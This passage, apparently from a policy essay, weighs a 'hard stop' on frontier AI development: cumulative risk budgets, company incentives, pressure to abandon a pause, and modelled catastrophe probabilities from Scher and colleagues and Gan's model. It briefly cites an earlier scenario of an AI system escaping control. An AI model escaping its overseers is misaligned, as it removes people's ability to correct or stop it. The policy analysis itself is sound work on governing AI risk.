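The case for a hard stop is that exceptions add up. A training run that adds only half a percent of risk and might lead to a cure for a disease may look reasonable by itself, but ten such exceptions would add almost 5 percent, about as much as the original budget. Officials can't tighten the rule after a fatal mistake. They also can't reliably tell in advance which model will be dangerous, which is why Scher and colleagues reject waiting for clearer signs.

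A stop that everyone expects could also make companies more careful earlier, if each has its own allowance. A company that knows it can't get more has a reason to save some for its most valuable work and to pay for safeguards. If it expects officials to give way, it can use its allowance freely and ask for more later. It may even be in a stronger position after exceeding its allowance, because its customers will then depend on the new model.

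But governments would face great pressure to end a hard stop. If the budget ran out only because assessors revised an estimate, as in the earlier example of an escaped AI system, companies would dispute the new figure. Patients would still be waiting for treatments. Intelligence agencies might report a secret foreign project that nobody could confirm. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders could end up weighing the danger of such a project against that of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

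Abandoning a pause late could be worse than never pausing. In the version of Gan's model where nobody learns anything, a year's pause from month 15 raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 83 percent. The increase would be larger if fast catch-up adds danger. A broken agreement could also leave less careful developers in the lead, and governments would have monitoring powers they could misuse. Scher and colleagues accept this last risk, but think letting a few people control superintelligence would be more dangerous for freedom.

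These harms depend heavily on how the stop works. An early stop loses less if it fails, because the models that keep running are weaker. Withdrawing the strongest models removes most of the hazard of a late stop in the scenario, and limiting the speed of development afterwards makes catching up less dangerous. A hard stop has none of these protections if it is ordered late, covers only new development, and is kept by one country until its rivals catch up.
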